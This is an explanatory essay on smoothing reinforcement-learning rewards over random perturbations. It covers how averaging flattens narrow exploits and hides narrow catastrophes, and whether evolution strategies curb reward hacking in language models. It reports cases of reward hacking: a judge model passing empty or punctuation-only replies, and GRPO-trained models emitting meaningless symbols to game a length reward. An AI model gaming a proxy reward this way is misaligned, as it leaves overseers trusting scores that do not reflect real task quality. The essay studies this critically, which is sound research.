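# Averaging a Reward over Random Perturbations: Narrow Exploits, Narrow Catastrophes and the Choice of Noise Scale

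## What it means to smooth a reward, and what a narrow exploit or catastrophe is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and a training procedure adjusts the program so that later actions score higher. With mean smoothing, the procedure scores many slightly changed versions of an action and uses their average as the reward. The average varies less sharply than the original score, so it is easier to maximize. Smoothing also lowers the reward for an action in a tiny region where the scoring rule gives bad work a high score, because most of the changed versions fall outside that region. For the same reason, it raises the reward for an action in a tiny region where something goes badly wrong.

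### Policies, proxies and reward hacking

The rule by which a program chooses its actions is its *policy*. A robot's policy turns sensor readings into movements; a language model's turns a prompt into a reply. The policy is usually a neural network, and its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Picture all the possible actions spread out on a map, with the reward as the height at each point. That is the *reward landscape*, and training is a climb. (The same picture works with replies on the map, or with parameter settings, and the choice turns out to matter a good deal.)

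Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, the *true utility*, so training maximises a *proxy reward* that approximates it. For language models, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of proxy: a reward model trained on human comparisons of replies, a fixed rule that checks the final answer, or a second language model that acts as judge.

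*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines *reward hacking* as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The paper treats a proxy as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. It proves that when policies may mix their actions at random in any proportions, every proxy is hackable apart from trivial cases, such as a reward that never varies. Whether averaging can help with a given flaw is a separate question, which depends on how wide a region the flaw covers.

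A *narrow exploit* is a small region where the proxy is high and the true utility is not. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one while training a language model on questions with known answers. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each reply with the reference answer and returned yes or no. Training collapsed, with replies shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). They consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them, yet the judge kept passing them. In further tests, even a single colon could pass, and GPT-4o, a widely used judge, accepted punctuation-only replies up to 35% of the time.

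A *narrow catastrophe*, or pit, is a small region where the true utility is disastrously low, whether or not the proxy records it. In *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs*, Fyhr and Akselsson (2012) reviewed 60 Swedish errors with injected or infused cancer drugs, including one in which a nurse preparing vincristine turned a dose of 2.0 mg into 20 mg. The patient suffered serious neurological harm, needed a respirator for a time, and died seven months later, though the review counts the case as harm, not among the deaths to which an error may have contributed. No reward function was involved, but suppose a language model writes the preparation instructions. Most one-character errors in them would be harmless typos, but dropping the decimal point from "2.0 mg" would multiply the dose by ten.

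### Averaging over a neighbourhood

Write f for the reward landscape and x for a point on it. The smoothed reward, in the form that Na and Lee (2026) give in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, is

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σε)], with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Here ε is a random vector whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The *noise scale* σ sets the size of the perturbation σε, and E is the average over all draws of ε. In practice, a program estimates this average by drawing a finite number of ε's, scoring x + σε for each, and taking the mean of the scores.

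Na and Lee illustrate smoothing with a toy problem. An action is a number between −1 and 1, and the reward is 1 if the action falls in a narrow interval around 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This reward is flat almost everywhere, so a program that follows the slope has no direction to move in. After smoothing, the reward at any action equals the chance that a perturbed copy lands in the interval, which rises gradually as the action approaches 0.5. Smoothing also lowers the peak. If the interval extends 0.05 to either side of 0.5, the peak falls from 1 to about 0.68 with a noise scale of 0.05, and to about 0.08 with a noise scale of 0.5.

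The slope of the smoothed landscape equals E[f(x + σε)·ε]/σ, so it can be estimated from scores alone, without derivatives of f. *Evolution strategies*, the training method that Salimans, Ho and colleagues revived in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), uses this formula. The method perturbs the policy's parameters many times, runs each perturbed policy, weights each perturbation by the resulting score, and moves the parameters along the weighted sum. It also works on language models. Cho and Han note in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) that the objective there is again f_σ, which is smooth even when the raw reward only marks an answer right or wrong.

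The smoothed landscape's best point may lie somewhere else, though, and its highest value can never exceed that of the original. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) offers only the hope that the two best points are close together, since "in general no guarantees can be given". *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) suggests shrinking the noise as training goes on, which brings back the original optimum and presumably any narrow exploit along with it.

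Smoothing a reward is different from adding random error to the score. Averaging f(x + noise) gives a new function, whereas averaging f(x) + noise gives back f(x) if the noise has mean zero. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2026) works out how score noise affects a standard training method. Error with mean zero leaves the expected direction of each update unchanged and adds only scatter, which shrinks as the number of trials grows. Averaging over more trials does not remove a systematic bias in the reward, and an exploit is such a bias.

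*Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) includes two tests that distort the reward in different ways. In the first, each query returns the true score plus a fresh random error, and σ is the size of that error. In the second, the reward has a fixed bump that is the same at every query, and σ is the bump's width in the space of actions. Averaging a thousand queries of the same action removes the random error but leaves the bump unchanged. Lowering the bump requires averaging over neighbouring actions.

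### What the noise can perturb

The formula leaves open what x is. There are at least four candidates:

- **An action.** A policy that draws its actions from a bell curve around a preferred action already smooths in this sense, as Na and Lee show. Ordinary policy-gradient training, which samples actions and reinforces the ones that scored well, puts its noise here.
- **An output**, such as a text. Sentences have no bell curve, so somebody has to decide which edits count as small: a changed character, a swapped word, a paraphrase.
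- **The policy's parameters**, which is where evolution strategies put the noise.
- **The reward model's weights.** The reply stays fixed and the scorer varies, so the average shows how far a high score depends on the exact weights of one scorer.

A feature that is narrow in one of these spaces may be broad in another. The overdose is narrow as text, because 2.0 and 20 are a keystroke apart and the bad instruction is a tiny fraction of the texts near it. In milligrams the danger is broad, because doses above 20 mg are dangerous too. The openers that fooled the judge are a tiny fraction of all possible replies, but they seem to be part of a broad region among very short ones. On one of the datasets that Zhao and colleagues used, the Qwen judge passed all ten of the near-empty replies they tried, including a blank space, at rates between 25% and about 70%. Replacing one near-empty reply with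 another would therefore barely lower the average reward.

When Salimans and colleagues randomly perturbed the parameters of networks for some Atari games, the resulting policy tended to take one particular action whatever was on the screen. Such policies are a tiny part of the space of behaviours, but they evidently filled a large part of the nearby parameter space. In other cases, a small change in parameters can change behaviour greatly. The relation between the two spaces depends on how strongly the action responds to a change in parameters. Ackermann and colleagues can infer flatness in one space from flatness in the other only by assuming that the policy has Gaussian noise of fixed size and that the proxy's slope changes gradually from action to action. They concede that for language models even the distance between two replies is hard to define.

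### Exploits, recorded catastrophes and unrecorded ones

Smoothing operates on the proxy because only the proxy can be computed during training. The effect of smoothing on a narrow feature therefore depends on where the feature appears.

| Case | In the proxy reward | In the true utility | Effect of smoothing the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow exploit | High peak | No peak | Lowers the false peak |
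| Recorded catastrophe | Deep pit | Deep pit | Makes the pit shallower, and can hide it |
| Unrecorded catastrophe | No pit | Deep pit | None; the proxy holds no trace of it |

The same overdose can fall in either of the lower rows, depending on what the grader of the instructions checks. If the grader checks every dose against a table, the error receives a large penalty and the catastrophe is recorded. Averaging over neighbouring texts then dilutes that penalty with the good scores of nearly identical, safe pages. If the grader scores only clarity and completeness, the page with 20 mg does as well as the page with 2.0 mg, and no noise scale will change that. Two worlds with the same proxy but different true utilities have the same smoothed proxy, so noise cannot reveal dangers the designers forgot to score.

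(A narrow peak can also be genuine. The rewarded interval in Na and Lee's toy may simply be a task that demands precision, and smoothing lowers that peak too.)

The case for flattening the proxy usually depends on an assumption about the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues assume that it changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between actions. If so, any steeper change in the proxy must be an error, and training loses nothing of value by steering away from it. But if distance is measured in keystrokes, the assumption excludes cases such as a lethal dose that is one keystroke from a correct one. They suggest using a distance that tracks meaning instead, under which the two instructions may be far apart. A language model's internal representation might provide such a distance. The argument then depends mostly on the choice of distance, and somebody has to check that it separates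 actions whose true rewards differ sharply.

### From random search to smoothed classifiers

Noise was first used in optimisation as a way to search. In the 1960s Matyas described a method that adds a random vector to the current solution and keeps the result if it is better, and in the same decade Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began to develop evolution strategies in Germany. Later versions improve the average reward over all the perturbed points, rather than keeping the better of two. The perturbations don't have to follow a bell curve. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (Gao and Sener, 2022) derives three other distributions that give estimates of the slope with provably smaller error.

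A second line of work added a fresh random vector to each input every time it was used in training, to stop neural networks from fitting individual data points too closely. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that, when the noise is small, this amounts to minimising the usual error plus a penalty proportional to the noise variance times the squared slope of the network's output with respect to its input. Bishop also warned against confusing noise on the inputs with noise on the target values, which the network averages away.

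Smoothing was later used to defend classifiers against deliberate attacks. An attacker can often flip a classifier's answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classify many noisy copies of the image and return the most common answer (a vote, where reward smoothing takes a mean). They prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result, and that this size grows with σ and with the margin of the vote. Their intuition is that large random perturbations "drown out" small malicious ones. However, accuracy on unaltered images falls as σ grows. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier got 67% of them right at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.50 and 44% at 1.00.

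Averaging over random perturbations suits image classifiers because a change too small to see doesn't alter what a picture shows. If the classifier gives a different answer in a small region near the picture, that answer is a mistake, and averaging it away loses nothing. A reward function has no such guarantee, and a small region of very low reward may be the most important part of the function.

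A noise scale large enough to remove exploits can also hide dangers, as Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed with two small landscapes in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. The first has a string of minor peaks on the way to the highest one. Evolution strategies passed over the minor peaks and reached the top with a noise scale of 0.16, but got stuck with smaller scales. The second is shaped like a doughnut, with high reward around a hole where the reward is zero. There, a scale of 0.16 put the policy in the middle of the hole, while a scale of 0.04 kept it out.

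## Why averaging flattens peaks and pits by the same rule

Evolution strategies passed over the minor peaks and settled in the hole for the same reason. Averaging treats high and low values alike. A few lines of algebra show how much height a peak loses, how much depth a pit loses, and why these amounts are equal when the peak and pit have the same shape.

### The mirror image of a reward

Take any reward f and turn it upside down, so that a score of 10 becomes −10. Every peak becomes a pit of the same shape. Now smooth the upside-down version:

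(−f)_σ(x) = E[−f(x + σε)] = −E[f(x + σε)] = −f_σ(x).

Flipping the sign of a reward and then smoothing it gives the same landscape as smoothing it and then flipping the sign, because an average is a sum divided by the number of terms. If smoothing lowers an exploit from 10 to 1, it therefore raises a pit of the same shape from −10 to −1. This does not depend on the noise following a bell curve, so another distribution with the same spread in every direction would still flatten peaks and pits by the same rule.

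The same reasoning applies to sums. If a reward landscape consists of a broad hill, a narrow exploit and a narrow pit, smoothing it gives the sum of the smoothed hill, the smoothed exploit and the smoothed pit. Mobahi (2016), in *Closed Form for Some Gaussian Convolutions*, uses this to smooth complicated functions one term at a time. How smoothing changes a pit therefore depends only on the pit's own shape and the noise.

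Averaging applies the same arithmetic to peaks and pits, but the effects on training differ because training moves the policy toward higher reward. Lowering a false peak removes reward that would have drawn the policy in, while filling a pit removes a penalty that would have kept it out.

### Curvature sets the size of the change

When the noise is small, there is a simple approximation for how much the reward at each point changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, derive it from a Taylor expansion, which describes a function near a point by its value, its slope and its curvature there:

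f(x + σε) ≈ f(x) + σ ε·∇f(x) + (σ²/2) εᵀHε.

Here ∇f is the list of slopes in each direction, and H (the Hessian) is the table of second derivatives, which measure curvature. Now average over the random vector ε. The slope term vanishes, because each entry of ε is positive as often as it is negative. In the curvature term, the product of two different entries averages to zero and the square of each entry averages to one. Only the diagonal of H survives, and the sum of that diagonal is the Laplacian, written Δf:

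f_σ(x) ≈ f(x) + (σ²/2) Δf(x).

Averaging lowers the reward at the top of a peak, where the reward curves downwards in every direction and Δf is negative, and raises it at the bottom of a pit, where Δf is positive. If the peak and the pit have equal and opposite curvature, the two corrections are the same size. On a straight slope there is no correction.

Zhang and colleagues regard this correction as a benefit. They minimise a loss, where low is good, and the correction steers the search towards flat minima and away from sharp ones with the same loss. One of their tests uses the function (y·z − 1)²/2, where y and z are lists of 100 numbers each. Any pair with y·z = 1 is a perfect solution, and the flattest solutions have y = z. Ordinary gradient descent, which follows the exact slope, left the curvature almost unchanged. A search with a noise scale of 0.1 reduced it steadily. Larger scales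 reduced it more but left a larger error in the loss.

However, the convergence proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. The corresponding reward is an upside-down bowl, a hill with no pits, so the correction can only be a penalty. Their proof therefore covers only the penalty, which is the half of the rule that people usually want. The bonus for sitting in a pit follows from the same equation, but their theorem excludes landscapes with pits.

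The penalty is large enough to measure in language models. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies with σ = 0.001 to train Qwen 2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles. Before training, perturbing the parameters barely changed the average score. As training raised the model's score, the perturbed copies fell further behind, until all thirty copies in a generation scored below the unperturbed model, which still kept improving. The second-order rule predicts such a gap near a peak, equal on average to σ²/2 times the total downward curvature.

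Once the noise is no longer small the approximation breaks down, but the symmetry does not. Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster (2023), in *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)*, point out that Gaussian smoothing obeys the heat equation. In the notation used here,

∂f_σ/∂σ = σ Δf_σ.

When σ increases slightly, the averaged reward at each point changes in proportion to its curvature there. Heat spreads through a metal plate by the same law, cooling hot spots and warming cold ones. At every noise scale, increasing σ further therefore lowers the remaining peaks and raises the remaining pits.

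### How much of a bump survives

For one shape there is an exact answer. Let the feature be a Gaussian bump,

A·exp(−‖x − c‖²/(2w²)),

with its centre at c, height A and width w. At a distance w from the centre, about 61% of the height is left. A positive A makes the bump an exploit, and a negative A makes it a pit.

Smoothing blurs this bell curve with another bell curve, of width σ. The result is again a bell curve, and the squares of the widths add, just as the variances of two independent measurement errors do. The new width is therefore √(w² + σ²). The volume under the bump stays the same, so the height has to fall by the ratio of the old width to the new one, once for each of the d dimensions:

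new height = A·(w²/(w² + σ²))^(d/2).

Mobahi gives the full proof. The height A is only a multiplier in this formula, so its sign has no effect on the share that survives. That share depends on the ratio of σ to w and on the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | σ = w/10 | σ = w | σ = 10w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.03 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
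| 100 | 0.61 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

In one dimension, a bump of width 0.1 keeps about 10% of its height under noise of scale 1. When the noise is as wide as the bump, the bump keeps 71% of its height in one dimension, 3% in ten dimensions, and about 10⁻¹⁵ of it in a hundred.

Dimension matters so much because Gaussian perturbations get longer as it increases. Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* that the length is close to σ√d in many dimensions, with a spread of only about 0.7σ however large d becomes. Almost all the perturbed points therefore lie in a thin shell around the original point. If σ = w and d = 100, the shell is about ten widths from the centre of the bump, and the bump has almost no height that far out.

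The second-order approximation is accurate only while σ√d is well below w. For a bump with σ = w in ten dimensions, it predicts a loss of 500% of the height, which is more than averaging could remove. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove a related result for a broad class of rewards. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of parameters grows, the update of evolution strategies converges to the slope of the unsmoothed reward, so noise that small flattens neither peaks nor pits.

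If the reward changes by at most M per unit of distance, smoothing changes it by at most about Mσ√d, because perturbations in d dimensions lie near a shell of radius σ√d. The reward −M‖x‖ shows that the factor of √d is needed, since smoothing lowers its peak by about Mσ√d. Cho and Han omit this factor, stating a bound of Mσ and calling it negligible at σ = 0.001. For a model with a billion parameters, the missing factor is about 30,000.

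The table assumes a bump that is equally narrow in every direction, but real features may not be. If a pit has width w in only k directions and hardly changes in the others, noise along those other directions makes no difference, and the exponent becomes k/2 instead of d/2. If the widths differ, each direction contributes its own factor, w_i/√(w_i² + σ²). For k = 1, Mobahi proves that smoothing a function of any shape that varies along a single line is the same as smoothing it in one dimension. With σ = w, a pit that is narrow in two directions keeps half its depth, regardless of how many parameters the policy has.

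So the same rule can affect an exploit and a pit in the same landscape very differently. With σ = w, an exploit that is narrow in twenty directions keeps about a thousandth of its height, while a pit that is narrow in two keeps half its depth. If the pit is instead narrow in twenty directions and the exploit in two, the pit almost disappears and the exploit keeps half its height.

Some evidence suggests that few directions matter in language models. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which a small number of directions accounts for most of the improvement in reward during fine-tuning, and another study that taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters. Dailey and colleagues count the directions that carry the curvature with an "effective rank", which equals r if r directions curve equally and the rest are flat. But these findings describe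 the landscape around a model that is already fairly good, or the directions in which it can improve. An exploit or a pit elsewhere in the landscape could have a different shape and a quite different k.

### Shallower and wider, but not deleted

Averaging spreads each point's reward over its neighbours with weights that add up to one, so the total reward over the whole map stays the same. For a Gaussian pit in d dimensions, the depth times the width to the power d therefore doesn't change. For example, noise of scale 1 turns a one-dimensional pit with depth 1 and width 0.1 into one with depth about 0.1 and width about 1.

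Smoothing spreads the pit out instead of removing it, so enough depth can make up for narrowness. Suppose the pit in this example has a depth of 1,000. After smoothing, the reward at its centre is about −100, which is still a large penalty. Two units from the centre, or twenty pit widths, the smoothed reward is about −14, whereas the original reward there is effectively zero. A policy climbing the smoothed reward would therefore start to turn away long before it reached the edge of the original pit.

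The depth a pit needs to survive averaging rises steeply with the number of narrow directions, k. To leave a depth of D after averaging, the original pit must be D·(1 + σ²/w²)^(k/2) deep. With σ = 10w, that is about ten times D for one narrow direction, a hundred times for two and ten billion times for ten. An exploit can survive if its peak is higher by the same factor and the proxy allows scores that high, which a yes-or-no judge does not.

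Starnes and colleagues compare Gaussian smoothing with smoothing based on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. They describe Gaussian smoothing as an attempt to remove shallow minima whatever their width, and Hamilton–Jacobi smoothing as an attempt to remove narrow minima whatever their depth. Their description of Gaussian smoothing is too strong, since the formula above shows that width matters a great deal. But the contrast is useful, because a sufficiently deep pit always noticeably lowers the Gaussian average around it, while Hamilton–Jacobi smoothing could remove a narrow pit despite its depth.

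Averaging can also create a peak where the original reward had none. Starnes and colleagues report an earlier finding that Gaussian smoothing can introduce an artificial minimum between two sharp valleys that lie close together. For a reward being maximized, the same effect is a false peak between two sharp real ones, because the average there includes high reward from both sides. A ring of high reward around a hole can likewise create a false peak at the hole.

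### Five landscapes with two parameters

Lehman and colleagues built such a ring, and four other landscapes, to settle an argument about evolution strategies. Many researchers regarded the method as a roundabout way to estimate the slope of the reward, the same in principle as finite differences, where a program changes each parameter slightly and measures how the reward changes. Lehman and colleagues replied that finite differences climb f, whereas evolution strategies climb f_σ. In each landscape the reward depends on two parameters, so every run can be plotted in two dimensions.

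| Landscape | Shape | Evolution strategies | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleeting Peaks | Reward rises to the right, with small peaks before the highest one | σ = 0.16: ignores the small peaks and reaches the top. σ = 0.048: hops from one small peak to the next and sticks on the last. σ = 0.002: sticks on the first | Stick on a small peak |
| Donut | A hill with a hole of zero reward at its summit | σ = 0.16: settles in the middle of the hole. σ = 0.04: keeps clear of it. σ = 0.002: sits right along its edge | End up along the edge |
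| Narrowing Path | A ridge that rises and narrows to the right | σ = 0.12: stops early. Smaller scales get further | Follow the whole path |
| Gradient Gap | A slope interrupted by a strip of zero reward | σ = 0.18: crosses the strip. Smaller scales don't | Stop at the strip |
| Gradient Cliff | The same slope, with nothing worth reaching beyond the edge | σ = 0.18: stays on the high ground | Stop at the edge |

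The bump formula explains the Donut. As an invented example, suppose we subtract a plug of height 1 and width 0.05 from the summit of a hill of height 1 and width 0.4, which leaves zero reward at the centre. At σ = 0.16, the hill keeps 86% of its height and the plug keeps 9%, so the smoothed reward at the centre is about 0.77. This is the highest value on the smoothed map, so the policy goes there. At σ = 0.04, the hill keeps 99% and the plug keeps 61%. The smoothed reward is then 0.38 at the centre and nearly 0.9 on the ring around it, so the policy stays on the ring.

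Lehman and colleagues plotted the average reward of the perturbed policies alongside the reward of the unperturbed policy at their centre. In the Donut at σ = 0.16, the two curves diverged as the centre moved into the hole. The average was accurate for the perturbed policies, most of which were on the ring, but anyone who used the central policy without noise would get the hole's low reward.

Fleeting Peaks and the Donut are separate landscapes, but one reward could contain both problems. Smoothing acts on each term of a sum separately, so if the small peaks and the hole were far apart on a single map, each would be smoothed almost as it was on its own. A noise scale of 0.16 would then flatten the peaks and fill the hole in the same landscape. Lehman and colleagues chose the widths of both features, so the experiment doesn't show that every noise scale large enough to flatten the exploits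 must also hide the dangers.

In the Narrowing Path, smoothing leads to a lower reward. The better solutions lie further along the ridge, where a perturbed policy is more likely to fall off the side. At σ = 0.12, the average reward stops rising long before the ridge does. Lehman and colleagues concede that a large noise scale is a poor choice here if the aim is to find one excellent policy and its fragility doesn't matter.

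The Gap and the Cliff test whether evolution strategies simply keep moving forward regardless of reward. Lehman and colleagues gave finite differences *momentum*, which carries part of each earlier step into the next. With momentum of 0.8 or more, finite differences also crossed the Gap, but they ran off the Cliff too. Evolution strategies crossed only where the far side had a higher reward, because some of the perturbed policies landed there and scored well.

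This is an advantage of averaging, but it has the same cause as the failure in the Donut. The policy can cross the strip because the high scores on the far side outweigh the zeros inside it in the average. If the strip had held large negative rewards instead of zeros, the outcome would have depended on how large they were. The strip is narrow in only one direction, so averaging would preserve even a moderate penalty fairly well.

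### A simulated humanoid with 167,000 parameters

Two-parameter maps are easy to draw and easy to distrust. Lehman and colleagues therefore ran a second test on a standard benchmark, in which a neural network with about 167,000 parameters makes a simulated humanoid walk. They compared networks from three training methods, all with a score of about 6,000, which counts as a competent gait:

- evolution strategies with σ = 0.02, a value that Salimans and colleagues had originally picked for performance and not for robustness;
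- a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best-scoring networks and mutates them at random, with a noise scale of 0.00224;
- TRPO, a policy-gradient method that never perturbs the parameters.

Lehman and colleagues took ten independently trained networks from each method and measured each one's ordinary score over 1,000 trials. They then made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of every network and ran each copy 100 times. The robustness score was the copies' median result divided by the original's, so 0.5 means that the typical copy did half as well. Under perturbations of scale 0.02, the networks from evolution strategies were significantly more robust than those from either of the other methods (p < 0.01). This held even when the genetic algorithm's networks were tested only with the smaller perturbations used in their training. TRPO's networks were more robust than the genetic algorithm's, a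 difference that Lehman and colleagues did not explain.

The genetic algorithm is a useful control because it also mutates parameters at random but does not optimize the average reward over the mutants. The control is imperfect because its noise was about nine times smaller than that of evolution strategies. Larger mutations had made its training unstable, which suggests that robust networks are uncommon in this landscape and that evolution strategies did not find them by chance.

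Raisbeck and colleagues objected to the larger claim. They proved that in many dimensions the update of evolution strategies becomes nearly proportional to that of finite differences, because all the perturbations have almost the same length. They argued that the striking pictures depended on the choice of σ and on having only two dimensions. But their version of finite differences uses the same large random perturbations as evolution strategies, whereas Lehman and colleagues had meant tiny changes to one parameter at a time. When the noise scale is large, both of the methods being compared therefore follow the smoothed landscape. Raisbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the shared update matches the slope of the original reward only if σ is small, and that a perturbation is generally much longer than σ. In the humanoid test, the typical length of a perturbation, σ√d, is about 8.

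So the case that noise flattens peaks and pits survives the objection and, if anything, extends to any method that estimates slopes from large random steps. Raisbeck and colleagues doubted that training could succeed at noise scales where the update no longer matches the original slope. The Sudoku runs of Dailey and colleagues are evidence against that, at least in part. Training worked better at σ = 0.001, where every perturbed copy came to score below the parent, than at 0.0001 or 0.00025, where some copies still beat it.

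A later comparison also found that evolution strategies produce more robust policies but can reach lower scores. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) adapted the robustness test, scaling the perturbation of each layer to the size of its weights so that networks with large weights gained no advantage. They measured how far they could perturb a policy before half of its copies failed the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated the largest perturbations of any method, and larger ones than those trained with PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, in every setting. However, the policy-gradient methods scored higher on HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to finely tuned solutions on narrow peaks, which noise smooths over, much as in the Narrowing Path.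 Evolution strategies also need more trials to learn, which may account for part of the gap.

In these larger tests, researchers looked for wide peaks around good policies and found them. Nobody looked for pits that averaging had flattened, so the evidence that it flattens them comes from the algebra and the Donut. The two robustness scores would not have revealed such a pit, because both describe the typical perturbed copy. If one copy in twenty had made the humanoid fall at its first step, the median would hardly have changed.

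## Whether averaging stops reward hacking in trained systems

Since 2025, researchers have used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, and one team reports that the method makes reward hacking less likely. They say this is because a hacked model sits on a narrow peak in the reward, which averaging over perturbed copies flattens. In their test, evolution strategies produced no hacks, while a rival method produced some. But the test can't show that averaging was the reason, and many hacks may not be narrow.

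### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjust every parameter of models with up to 8 billion of them. At each step, their program scores the answers of 30 perturbed copies of the current model, with a noise scale of 0.001, and changes the model's parameters by

(α/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where N is 30, εᵢ is the random vector for copy i, and α is a step size, usually 0.0005. Zᵢ is the copy's score, counted in standard deviations above or below the average of the thirty. The model therefore moves towards the copies that did better than average and away from those that did worse.

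Thirty copies is surprisingly few, since earlier work used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters. The copies decode greedily, always choosing the most probable next token, so any difference between two scores comes from the parameters and not from random sampling.

Qiu and colleagues argue that this procedure is hard to hack. They say that reinforcement learning optimises a single solution, while evolution strategies optimise a distribution of models, as Lehman and colleagues had pointed out for smaller networks. They write that a hacked model "usually does not have a high-quality solution distribution around it". If so, the average score around a hacked model would be poor, and training would move elsewhere.

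This overstates the contrast, because ordinary reinforcement learning also averages the reward, but over outputs instead of parameters. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, describing both methods as ways to smooth a jagged reward. Their argument therefore depends on hacks being narrow in parameter space specifically.

### Rewarding a model for short answers

The evidence comes from a very simple task. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters, to answer briefly. The reward was minus the difference in length, in characters, between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. For the training prompt "Solve: 3 + 5 =", the shortest correct answer is "8", but "7" or a semicolon also earns the maximum reward because only length counts.

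The only other training prompt asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The reference answer was "No". Given the premise, "Yes" is arguably the right answer, but the reward only counts the letters. The test consisted of eight other questions, such as what the capital of France is.

The comparison method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the tokens in the better ones more probable. Developers often add a penalty, weighted by β, on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

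With the penalty weight β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes learned to give short answers made of meaningless symbols. Larger values of β prevented this. Evolution strategies produced no such answers, even without a penalty. The table gives means and standard deviations over four runs of 1,000 steps, for settings with an average reward above 0.85. Qiu and colleagues rescaled the reward so that 1 means the length matches exactly and 0 means it is off by 2,000 characters.

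| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| Evolution strategies | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
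| Evolution strategies | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

Evolution strategies had a clear practical advantage over GRPO on this task. With σ = 0.0015, they slightly exceeded GRPO's best reward at about half the KL divergence, and their results varied much less from run to run.

However, Qiu and colleagues left the hacked runs out of the averages, so the rows for β = 0 and β = 0.01 cover only runs that did not hack the reward. That probably explains why GRPO appears to have stayed closest to the original model when it had no penalty for moving away from it. The number of runs is also small. Evolution strategies had four runs at each of three noise scales, and finding no hacks in twelve runs is still compatible with a true hacking rate of about one in five.

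If the rescaling is linear, the best average score of 0.919 means that answers missed the target length by about 160 characters, or a sentence or two when one word would do. A model that answered all eight test questions with a single meaningless symbol would miss by less than two characters on average and score 0.999, while an honest model that gave one-word answers would score 1. Evolution strategies scored well below both, so the test doesn't show which of the two behaviors longer training would have produced.

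Accounts differ on whether evolution strategies hacked the reward at all. A post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, summarised *Evolution Strategies at Scale* soon after the paper appeared in September 2025. The post, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, mentions "a couple of examples" of hacking by the method but doesn't give them. The 2025 version of the paper states that there were none, and the February 2026 revision reports none. The published abstract claims "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking", which is consistent with both accounts.

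Even if there were none, the cause remains open, because the table fits two explanations from Qiu and colleagues equally well. One is the argument about neighbours. The other is that reinforcement learning samples at every token, so it has many chances to find an odd symbol that earns a high score, and it then makes that symbol more probable. The copies in evolution strategies decode greedily, so they output such a symbol only if a perturbation makes it the most probable choice. If no copy ever output one, the scores had no false peak for averaging to flatten.

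Qiu and colleagues present smoothing as a hypothesis and write that direct evidence for it "still needs to be obtained". Their GRPO runs produced hacked models, but they report no measurement of the reward around any of them.

### Closeness to the original model

Later work weakens the case that evolution strategies are a cautious method in general. Some readers took that view because of the low KL divergence, and the LessWrong post compares the method to proposals for making AI systems conservative by design.

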